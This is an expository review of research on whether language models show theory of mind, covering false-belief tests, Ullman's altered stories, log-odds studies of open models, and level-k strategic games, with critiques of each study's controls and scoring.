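The last alteration adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should think it is there. A model that has learned from many retellings that people in such stories look in the wrong place would answer correctly for John but incorrectly for Mark.

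Ullman compares the model to a machine that answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. We would suspect that the machine had memorised the tables, not that it had learned 99% of multiplication, because a general method should also work on larger numbers. For the same reason, Ullman thinks a few well-chosen failures should outweigh a high average score.

Kosinski objected, correctly, that eight variations on two of his 40 tasks don't show how often the model fails. But Ullman's argument requires only that the failures be systematic, and the model gave the wrong answers probabilities of 87% to 99%, which is too high for the errors to be occasional slips. Results with closer probabilities deserve less weight. Ullman also tried the continuation "She loves eating" with the transparent bag, and the model gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An accidental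 double space in the prompt made "chocolate" the more likely answer.

Kosinski then made the tasks much stricter. Each task now had a false-belief story and three true-belief controls, in which small changes make the character's belief correct. It also had reversed versions of all four stories, with the two contents or locations swapped. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the eight stories came with one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

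Rewriting the stories in response to reviewers lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%. So on most of the tasks it had seemed to solve, it failed to adjust when the character knew the truth. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. If anything, this comparison understates GPT-4's ability, because studies of children score more leniently. Under the stricter scoring used for the models, a model that answered each prompt correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 72% of the tasks.

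Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. Given only the first sentence, that the bag is full of popcorn, the model predicted in 99% of runs that Sam would tell a friend she had found popcorn. "Chocolate" became more likely after the label was mentioned, and practically certain after the sentence in which Sam doesn't look inside. The answer changes with the information Sam has, but it would change at the same sentences if the model were only responding to a pattern of a false label and an unopened bag.

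### What a transparent container tests

Kosinski also replied to Ullman that a model might fail the transparent-bag test because it doesn't understand transparency, in which case the failure wouldn't show whether it has theory of mind. He compared this to children from poor families who once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was.

The problem extends beyond one weak model. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2023) tested Ullman's alterations systematically. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Random choice between the two foods would be correct 50% of the time, so the models were following the label rather than guessing.

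Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which the models went wrong. In their stories, a character such as Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to complete "She loves eating". They added one inference at a time that the model might have missed, and sampled each of 14 stories 20 times. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time without these additions. Stating that anyone can see inside the container made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the model didn't understand transparency. Stating that Anna looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and stating that she looks at it and recognises what is inside raised it to 90%.

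As a check that the improvement didn't come just from a longer story, another version said that Anna recognises what the label says, and accuracy was only 27%. Saying that she "visualizes" the contents gave 56%, so mentioning her mind helped somewhat, but less than stating that she recognised the ice cream. GPT-3.5 improved only to 54% even with the most helpful sentence.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails because it misses a common-sense inference, from looking at something to recognising it. The model wasn't simply repeating the label, because it abandoned the label when the story gave it sufficient reason. But working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind, and Ullman points out that young children can do it. A sentence saying that Anna recognises the contents supplies most of that inference. The 90% result therefore shows that GPT-4 could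 use a statement about what Anna knew, but doesn't show that it could work out what she knew.

Other researchers reported that GPT-4 passed a wide range of tests. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), one group credited it with "a very advanced theory of mind". *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did as well as or better than people on false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann report the objection that GPT-4's training data probably included the test sets from earlier work. OpenAI hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't check.

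### Forty-one open models

Researchers can read token probabilities directly from models with public weights. Suppose a story ends with "John thinks the book is in the", and a model gives "box", the old location, a probability of 0.03 and "basket", the new one, 0.02. The log-odds are log(0.03/0.02), or about 0.41 in favour of the old location. Other continuations get 95% of the probability here, but the log-odds would be the same if the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. The log-odds therefore show which of the two locations the model favours, but they don't show how likely it is to name either one.

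A model may also prefer "box" because it is a more common word. Researchers can cancel this preference by comparing two versions of a story that differ only in whether John saw the move. If the log-odds for the old location are 1.4 when he missed the move and 0.4 when he watched it, the model is sensitive to what John knows, but its accuracy is only 50% because it favours the old location in both versions.

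Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured both in 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They used 192 passages, 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, that some of them had written for a 2023 study. In each passage, a character either watches an object being moved or is away when it moves. The last sentence describes either where he thinks the object is or where he looks for it. The passages also vary which location they mention first and which they mention last, and they mention both equally often, so a model would gain no advantage by copying the most recent or most frequent location.

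Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Averaged over all the models, the odds of the old location were about 4.5 times as high when the character had missed the move as when he had seen it. But average accuracy was only 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. In the 2023 study, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% answered correctly.

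Larger models did better, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 8 percentage points. Trott and colleagues also found that, for every model, what the character knew still helped predict people's answers after controlling for the model's log-odds. People seem to have used something that the models' probabilities did not capture.

These figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The largest model in the main sample had 32 billion parameters. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, most with about 70 billion, all were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but the best scored only 73.4%. None of the models is more recent than early 2025, and none wrote out any reasoning before answering.

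The passages were new in 2023, but developers trained most of these models later, and Trott and colleagues don't report searching the training data for the passages. Any model that had seen them would probably have scored too high. Recall could therefore explain part of the models' sensitivity, but not why they did worse than people.

### "John thinks" and "John looks for"

The original study had an unplanned finding about the wording of the last sentence. Models gave more probability to the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the book move. People showed the same bias.

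The likely explanation is how people use "thinks". Someone who agrees that the book is in the box usually says that it is there, or that John knows it is. "John thinks it's in the box" often hints that he is wrong. Many sentences in text therefore use "thinks" before something doubtful or false, and a model can learn this association without working out what John saw.

The verb's effect on people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, but the effect of John's knowledge was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for how people respond to "thinks", but not for their full response to what John knows. The second conclusion applies only to what these models had learned from text, since a better model might learn more from the same text.

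The verb also matters for test design. Suppose "thinks" adds 1 to the log-odds of the old location. A model with log-odds of −0.5 on a false-belief story would move to +0.5 and get the right answer, but on a true-belief story the same shift would make a right answer wrong. A test that uses only false-belief stories and asks what people think will therefore overstate a model's ability. Some of Ullman's results may partly reflect this effect. Davinci-003 gave the old container 99% when completing a sentence about where Mark "thinks" the cat is, but 54% when completing one about where he "will look for" it.

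*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo 2 models through training and found the verb effect again. False-belief performance rose with both model size and the amount of training text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy at tracking the story's events improved earlier than false-belief accuracy and generally reached a higher level. The study also included questions about the character who moves the object, as Ullman did with Mark. On these questions, the effect of "thinks" was strongest when the *other* character should hold a false belief, as if the model also attributed that belief to the mover, who knew the truth.

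### Reasoning models and the altered stories

The models that failed Ullman's alterations answered immediately. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether models that reason before answering do better. Since Ullman's stories had been online for years, they wrote a new story for each alteration. They gave an answer a full point if it was correct and well explained, and half a point if it came close or the model corrected itself. The table adds up their published scores. Its right-hand column covers two alterations in which the character could see where the object is.

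| Model | Five other alterations (10 questions) | Visible objects (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

These models do far better than davinci-003 on the other alterations, and reasoning helps Claude. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a false label on it himself and later reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude replied that the label would override Jake's memory of what he had put in. When asked why, it reversed its answer. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, and doesn't give them a new ability to think about minds.

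All five failed on a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answer is the suitcase, because Adu can see the flower there when he returns. In Claude's reasoning, the story was "a classic false belief task" and the answer was the chest. We would expect this answer if the model had matched the story to a familiar type and applied the usual solution.

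De Haan and colleagues prefer another explanation, that one has to picture the room to notice that the flower is in plain view. They point out that recognising false-belief tests couldn't explain the models' good results on other tasks, such as stories about white lies and sarcasm. A simpler possibility is that many people would reasonably say that Adu will go to the chest first. In Ullman's version John looks around the room, but in the new one Adu only enters it, and he is described as not knowing what happened while he was away. The study had no human participants, so we can't tell whether the models made a mistake that people avoid.

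Adding a sentence to the story saying that Adu sees the flower on the suitcase would help to separate these explanations. If the model still answered "chest", it would be following the familiar pattern. If it switched to "suitcase", its earlier answer would have come from a missed inference or an ambiguous story.

The test's name in a model's output is weak evidence by itself that the model relied on recall. The name is accurate for an ordinary false-belief story, and someone who understands other minds might well mention it. It can also appear in a chain of thought without having had much effect on the answer. It is stronger evidence when the usual solution doesn't fit the story.

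An earlier study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues cite, gives a clearer sign of an overused pattern. On reworded Sally-type stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly, but only 36% of true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%). More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%. In o1, more effort raised the true-belief score, though only to 49%.

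A model that always named the old location would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief ones. Some of these reasoning models came closer to that pattern than GPT-4o did. This counts against calling them generally more robust, since averaging the two scores hides the change. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may score more evenly on the two kinds of question.

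### What each control excludes

Researchers have used or proposed five main ways of keeping recall out of the results.

| Control | What it excludes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Recall of a published story | A pattern that fits all such stories |
| Minimal pairs | A general preference for one of the two answers | A pattern tied to the detail that changes |
| True-belief controls | The assumption that the character is always wrong | A pattern that includes the right exceptions |
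| Searching open training data | Exact or nearly exact copies | Paraphrases, translations and patterns |
| Generated stories | Dependence on a handful of scenarios | Habits of the model that wrote them |

New items control for recall only in models trained before the items appeared. Kosinski could rely on the dates, because his assistant wrote the stories just before the models' training data ended. The same stories offer much weaker protection with later models. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of variations because developers could train on it, and he apologised in a footnote for probably having made future researchers' work harder anyway. New stories can also be flawed. De Haan and colleagues wrote one in which Jake, a shoe enthusiast, "is delighted" to find a box that he knows contains toys, then asked whether it was true that he was delighted. DeepSeek-R1's output alternated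 between what the story stated and what would make sense.

Minimal pairs, which are stories that differ in a single detail, give the most precise information about why a model fails. Pi and colleagues, for instance, changed "recognizes what is inside" to "recognizes what it says". But the model may have learned what usually follows from that detail. In Trott and colleagues' passages, for example, the character's absence reliably indicates that the old location is the right answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a study of models' internal states, uses stories in which copying, recency and familiar templates don't give the right answer.

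True-belief controls show when a model attributes mistakes or ignorance too freely. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Llama 2 beat people at recognising faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests, which varied how likely the speaker was to know, showed that this success was illusory and possibly due to a bias towards saying people don't know things. In false-belief tests, the controls had a large effect on davinci-003's score, so earlier results without them are hard to interpret.

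Researchers can search the training data of models such as OLMo and Pythia, because their developers have published it. They could look for long strings of words that a test story shares with the training text, then compare the model's accuracy on stories with and without a match. None of the false-belief studies discussed here reports such a search. It would be a better check for exact copies than any argument based on dates. But it would do little to rule out that the model had learned a general pattern, because the training text contains many stories in which someone doesn't know that something has changed.

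Generating stories allows larger tests than writing them by hand. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write most of a test with over 8,000 items and 46 types of task, and had people check every item. They revised or discarded items where GPT-5.1's original answer differed from the human annotators' answers, which may have removed some questions that it found hard. They then tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1. Most questions from existing types of task had an average accuracy of 90% to 100% across the models, but median accuracy was only about 20% on questions about what another person perceives. This is consistent with the difficulty models have with transparent containers and objects in plain view.

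Each of these controls rules out some patterns a model could use to answer, but leaves more elaborate ones. A model that always names the old location fails the true-belief controls. If it makes an exception when the character saw the move, it answers all of Trott and colleagues' passages correctly. If it makes a second exception when someone tells the character about the move, it also passes Kosinski's controls for the transfer test. It still fails when the container is made of glass, unless it learns an exception for that too. Ullman calls the end point of adding such exceptions a "smooth tiling of the space of possible examples".

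Kosinski thinks that models may acquire theory of mind precisely because their training text is full of people with false beliefs, and that children also learn from stories and conversations. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing a pass merely because the model learned from examples, but it doesn't show how general the resulting ability is. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to the published version of his study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge his controls but ask researchers to rule out associative learning as well, as those who study animals try to do.

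Reasoning about beliefs differs from a long list of exceptions in how it handles cases that the list doesn't cover. Suppose Sally comes back, lifts the basket and notices that it is lighter than before. Nobody has told her anything and she hasn't seen the marble, but a reader will realise that she may no longer expect to find it in the basket. If a model handled many such unusual cases, along with matched versions in which the basket's weight hasn't changed, its success would be hard to explain by patterns from the familiar tests.

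On present evidence, recall of particular stories can't explain most of GPT-4's success on Kosinski's tasks, and recent reasoning models have learned more than the fixed response that davinci-003 gave. It is still unclear whether they have learned a general method or a large set of patterns with gaps, particularly in reasoning about what people can see.

False-belief stories may not be the best test of whether a model reasons about other agents, because the model only has to describe someone else's situation. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, note the argument that such tasks can be solved without simulating anyone's mental states. They had models play repeated games against opponents instead.

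## Do models use beliefs about others when they must act in unfamiliar situations?

A model might correctly predict that Anna will choose "right" in the matching game and still choose "left" itself. It would pass a test of predicting Anna's choice without using that prediction to make its own. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for large language models, and found that models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, examines the same ability with a game in which a model's beliefs affect its score only through its moves.

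### Ask, tell or pass

The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The prompt describes a room with some empty containers, who puts what into them, and who leaves or comes back. It then specifies which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what a container holds or tell another player what it holds. Either action deducts half a point. The model can also pass, which deducts nothing.

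Suppose B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves the room, and D then swaps the apple for a ball. If B has to name what is in the bag, the model should tell B about the ball. If nobody has touched the bag, B will answer correctly without help, and the model should pass. If C has the outdated information instead, the model should let C answer wrongly.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios of this kind, ten times each. The scenarios are balanced so that a player who always makes the same plausible move scores 50%. Ten people recruited through AI alignment chat channels did well on every task.

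When models had to reply with only a move, the first token determined their choice. In this condition, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Some newer models matched human participants at tracking what other players knew, but none did much better than chance at detecting that their own information might be out of date. When models could reason in writing first, the best of them were nearly perfect on every task.

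To find out where the quick replies went wrong, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed but kept the rules the same. The table gives the average scores of seven capable models when they answered without written reasoning.

| What the model has to work out | From the story | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information is out of date | 53% | 92% |
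| Whether its teammate has missed a change | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
| Whether a teammate or an opponent will answer | 61% | 77% |

When given a list of what others believed, these models mostly chose the right move, so their main difficulty was working out the beliefs. Seven weaker models did not improve consistently with the list, which suggests that knowing what someone believes and knowing how to act on it are separate problems for them.

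Six of the capable models also answered direct questions about the same stories. When asked whether the teammate knew the contents for certain, they were right 95% of the time on average, not far above the 89% they achieved when acting. They named the teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time, but Ackerman scored that question only on stories in which the teammate was wrong. The models' usual mistake when acting was to tell the teammate something he already correctly believed, so a fair comparison would also ask about his belief in stories where he was right.

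The result about self-knowledge is weak for a different reason, because the scoring can count a player's better choice as wrong. In a typical scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model leaves the room while the others stay. If the model has to name the contents of the box, Ackerman counts only asking B as correct. Asking loses half a point and secures a full one, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing earns an average score equal to the probability that the apple is still in the box. A player who thinks this is 80% likely expects 0.8 points from passing, so she does better to pass even though she knows that somebody may have moved the apple.

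The direct questions avoid this problem. When Ackerman asked the models whether they knew "for certain" what the container held, they averaged only 61.5%, and Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.5%. So the blind spot looks real, but it affects what models say about themselves as much as what they do.

Ackerman also searched four public training datasets, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the prompts, a check missing from the false-belief studies. Most phrases appeared only a few times or never, but "leaves the room" appeared hundreds of thousands of times. The plot still resembles the Sally story, so a model could have learned something useful from similar stories. Ackerman's better evidence against simple matching is that accuracy fell when players' beliefs changed more often, while extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had little effect.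 We would expect this from a model that tracks beliefs, although a story in which an object moves away and back again is also less like the familiar plot.

### When two depths lead to the same move

Ackerman's game requires a model to work out what others know, but not what they think the model will do. Economists have games that test the second kind of reasoning, and researchers have tried the most famous of them on language models. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) question the results because the solutions have been in print for decades and because, in some of these games, players who reason to different depths make the same move.

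Their example is a negotiation game from an earlier study of models, simplified to a single round. Two players each claim part of a pool of items. If the claims are compatible, each player gets what she claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the pool holds five books and three hats, and a level-0 player, who doesn't think about her opponent, claims four books and one hat. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining one book and two hats. A level-2 player expects the level-1 claim, so she claims four books and one hat, just as the level-0 player does.

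If the pool is q and a level-0 player claims s, a level-1 player claims q − s and a level-2 player claims q − (q − s) = s. Claims at every even level match level 0 and claims at every odd level match level 1, whatever the items are worth to the players, so we can't infer a player's depth of reasoning from the claim.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a game to be distinguishable up to some depth K. Write a⁽⁰⁾ for the level-0 move, and a⁽ᵏ⁾ for the best reply to a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The condition is that

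a⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ a⁽ʲ⁾ whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K

If a game has a finite set of moves, the sequence must eventually repeat, so the game can measure depth only up to a limit. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, the levels' guesses never repeat, but if players must name whole numbers, the guesses at levels 9 and 10 both round to 1.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for measuring depth. In Zhang and Sarkar's first three games, each level's move differs from the previous level's by a constant step, with one exception at the greatest depth. In their version of the 11–20 game, players name a number from 50 to 70, and the best replies run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50. A model that works out the first reply can find the level-9 move without reasoning about other players, by subtracting 2 nine times.

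### The ring game

The fourth game, Ring 11–20, does not follow this pattern. Five players sit in a ring, and each names a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player earns the number she names. She earns a bonus of 10 if her number is exactly 3 less than her left neighbour's, and a separate bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbour's.

A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 20. Every other player expects both neighbours to be one level below her and therefore to name the same number. Her only replies worth considering are the number 3 below theirs, the number 7 above theirs, or 20, which pays 20 without any bonus.

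| Level | Neighbours expected to name | Payoff for 3 below | Payoff for 7 above | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not allowed | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not allowed | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not allowed | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | not allowed | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 + 10 = 22 | not allowed | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 19 + 3 = 22 | 19 |
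| 8 | 19 | 16 + 10 = 26 | not allowed | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 + 10 = 23 | not allowed | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 + 3 = 23 | 20 |

The sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and then it returns to 20. Because the numbers for levels 0 to 9 all differ, the game can measure depths up to 9. It can also expose a model that takes a shortcut by noticing the first three steps and continuing to subtract 3. Such a model would name 8 at level 4, where the best reply is 18, and would be wrong at every later level.

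### Results when the prompt gives the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, all 2026 models that could reason in writing before moving. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. For levels 0 to 3, it used nested descriptions, such as a thinker who assumes that you are a basic strategist. For levels 4 to 9, it named the level and included an explanation that each level makes the best reply to the one below. In the other condition, the prompt didn't describe the opponent, but the model could look up 30 moves from the opponent's earlier games.

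Each cell of the table shows the percentage of correct moves with a description first, then the percentage with past moves.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49 / 81 | 91 / 90.5 | 88.5 / 90 | 89.5 / 80.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54 / 14 | 92.5 / 10 | 87.5 / 14 | 91 / 18 |
| Nash demand | 49 / 2 | 83.5 / 1 | 88 / 2.5 | 86.5 / 0.5 |
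| Ring 11–20 | 41 / 61 | 86 / 64 | 71 / 66 | 87 / 55 |

When given a description, Qwen and DeepSeek did about as well in the ring game as in the other games. Always subtracting 3 would have given the right number at only three of the nine depths that Zhang and Sarkar scored. The game was newly constructed, so no published source could have supplied the answers, and these two models must have worked most of them out.

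Sonnet scored low because it consistently stopped one level short beyond level 4. In every game, at least 91% of its moves were within one level of the correct one. In the modified 11–20 game against a level-5 opponent, for example, it would expect 62 instead of 60, and reply with 60 instead of 58. Zhang and Sarkar checked the best replies that models wrote down while working towards an answer, and Sonnet's were correct, but it had taken one step too few. The errors begin where the prompt switches from describing levels to numbering them, so Sonnet may have miscounted the levels rather than reached the limit of its reasoning.

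Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each chain of thought without seeing the move and recorded what the player expected its opponent to do. When the player had a description of the opponent, this stated belief and the move implied the same depth of reasoning almost everywhere, even in Sonnet's mistakes. Pal and colleagues found much weaker agreement between older models' confidence and their bets. The true agreement is probably somewhat lower than reported, because Zhang and Sarkar had to leave out trials in which the belief or the move matched no single level, and confused reasoning is more likely to produce such trials. As with any chain of thought, agreement also doesn't establish that the written belief produced the move.

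A more basic limit is that the prompt tells the model that its opponent reasons about others, and how deeply, and for the deeper levels it also explains the recursion. High scores show that these models can carry out the recursion when the prompt sets it up, but not that they would think of an opponent this way without being told to.

### Results when the model has to infer the level

The second condition comes closer to testing that, and the scores look very poor in two of the four games. Zhang and Sarkar's way of scoring the moves probably accounts for much of the sharp fall in accuracy they report when models have to infer an opponent's depth from its play.

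The past moves come from a quantal-response formula, and the scores in the table come from the least noisy of three settings. A model gets credit only for the best reply to the opponent's most common move. When the opponent's moves vary, that reply often doesn't earn the most.

In the auction, each player bids from 0 to 10 and pays the bid whether or not it wins. The higher bidder receives 12, and a tie gives each player 6. A level-1 opponent expects a bid of 0. Under the formula, it bids 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% and 3 about 7%. The official answer is to bid 2, which earns 7.4 on average, but a bid of 3 earns 8.1. A model that made the best use of the record would therefore bid 3 and receive no credit. This would explain why the models were within one level of the official answer in 77% to 90% of auctions but matched it exactly in under 20%.

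The same problem is worse in the demand game. Each player demands a share of 20. If the demands fit within 20, both are paid in full. Otherwise, only the lower one is paid, at 80%. A level-1 opponent's most common demand is 19, but it makes up only about 41% of its recorded demands. The official reply of 18 earns 5.9 on average. The most profitable reply is 15, which earns 10.5 and is three levels away from the official one.

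Zhang and Sarkar also report that in the modified 11–20 game against a level-9 opponent, the models named 70 in 64 of 80 trials when the right answer was 50. They describe this as falling back to level 0. In that game, a player earns the number she names, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 less than the opponent's. By the same formula, the opponent names 52 about 76% of the time, so naming 50 earns about 68 on average, while naming 70 always earns 70.

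None of this proves that the models considered the whole record. Comparing each move with the best reply to the 30 moves the model saw would settle this, and Zhang and Sarkar say they have released the logs. Until someone makes that comparison, the low scores are poor evidence that models can't infer how an opponent thinks.

Zhang and Sarkar also counted how often a model wrote that its opponent was reasoning about it, for example that the opponent expected it to choose a certain number. The second condition's prompt did not suggest this. Sonnet did so in 6% of trials, Qwen in 28%, Gemma in 39% and DeepSeek in 66%. Each model was more accurate in those trials. DeepSeek, for instance, was right in 21% of them and in 10% of the rest. Zhang and Sarkar add that the models that mentalised more performed better, but their figures imply that Sonnet, which did it least, had the highest overall accuracy,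 about 21% against 17% or 18% for the others. The difference within each model is more interesting, though it may only reflect that models make such remarks more often in some games and levels than in others.

### When the payoffs change

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Georgousis and colleagues changed the incentives in a well-known game, which tests for recall in the same way as Ullman's altered stories. According to Zhang and Sarkar, the models kept playing the standard strategy even after the changes had moved the equilibrium.

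Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables. Performance fell sharply, which Zhang and Sarkar take as a sign that much of the earlier success was recall. The drop is weaker evidence of recall than a persistent wrong answer, because a random table may be harder to solve than a textbook game, and a model that calculates would then do worse too.

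Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, varied the game of guessing two-thirds of the average. They compared three standard models with three that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had trained to reason before answering, and collected 100 responses from each model in each version. When the target is four-thirds of the average, guesses rise with each level of reasoning. A level-1 player names 66.7, a level-2 player names 88.9, and the equilibrium is 100.

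The table shows the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model that best fits each set of responses.

| Player | Two-thirds, 11 players | Four-thirds, 11 players | Two-thirds, 2 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 | 0 | 2.33 |
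| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0 | 1.86 |
| People | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

All six models lost most or all of their apparent depth when the target became four-thirds. They had answered questions about the new rules correctly, and had given best replies when told what the others would name, so they understood the game. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had seen many discussions of the downward version and few of the upward one. But a depth estimate of zero means only that the guesses look scattered around 50. The models' play didn't follow the new incentives, but we can't tell from this result whether they were reciting numbers from the familiar game or doing something else.

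The estimated depth of reasoning for people is zero in the standard game but 3.01 in a version where the instructions didn't state the number of players. Depth estimates from this game evidently vary a good deal with its details, for people as well as models, so the estimates for people warrant some caution.

When only two players try to guess two-thirds of their average, the lower number always wins, because the target lies closer to it than to the higher one. A player can therefore name 0 and never lose, without predicting what the opponent will do. OpenAI's o1-preview played this version almost perfectly, while people in an earlier experiment mostly failed to see that 0 can't lose. The model's play did follow the changed incentives, but the two-player version has its own published literature, so the model may have learned the answer in training.

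Kader and Lee then had each model play ten rounds against copies of itself and showed it the average after each round. In the four-thirds game, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash raised its guesses to about 100. This shows that those models could respond to the incentives once they saw the results. They didn't need a theory of the other players to do so, since a model that just guessed the previous round's target would also raise its guesses.

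### Standard and reasoning models

The clearest advantage for reasoning models appeared in a less famous game. Two players each make a guess within their own range, and each tries to match a multiple of the other's guess. Suppose one player's multiple is 0.5 and her opponent can guess from 100 to 500. If she expects a random guess, which averages 300, she should guess 150. In this game, Kader and Lee estimated an average of 2.84 steps of reasoning for o1-preview, 1.94 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The average was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.78 for people.

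The analysis excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash because they almost always failed to give the best reply even when the question stated the opponent's guess. The arithmetic was too hard for them, so their failures aren't evidence about whether they use beliefs about others. Reasoning models' advantage in other games may also come partly from better calculation.

The contrast was weaker in the original 11–20 game. Two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who requests exactly 1 less than the other gets an extra 20. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned as deeply as people do, while o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet often seemed to choose 20 or to choose at random. Kader and Lee describe strategic reasoning as absent from standard models until reasoning models appeared, but these results are too uneven, and six models too few, to support such a sharp distinction.

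### Nineteen, nine and what people choose

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had GPT-4o play the 11–20 game 1,000 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of plays. In the original experiment, only 12% of students chose 19, and most chose 17 or 18.

The model's probability of about 0.87 for 19 therefore predicts people's choices very badly. It looks more like the choice of a single player who thinks one step ahead, expects the other to ask for 20, and occasionally makes a mistake. The same is true in two variants with different payoffs. The first pays 17 for any request below 20, plus the usual bonus. The second adds a bonus for asking for 20 when the opponent asks for 11. People moved towards higher numbers in both variants, and the share asking for 19 rose to 40% in the first and 47% in the second. GPT-4o still asked for 19 nearly every time.

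In all three versions, 19 is the best reply to 20, so a player who always thinks one step ahead has no reason to change. GPT-4o could therefore have been responding to the payoffs rather than repeating a memorised answer. Manning and Horton's new games are somewhat more informative. When they moved the range to 1–10 and replaced money with points, GPT-4o often chose 9, so it can't have been repeating the number 19. It could have been reasoning one step ahead or applying a learned rule to name the number just below the top, and these games don't show which. In a new game with numbers from 1 to 7, its choices were spread over several numbers.

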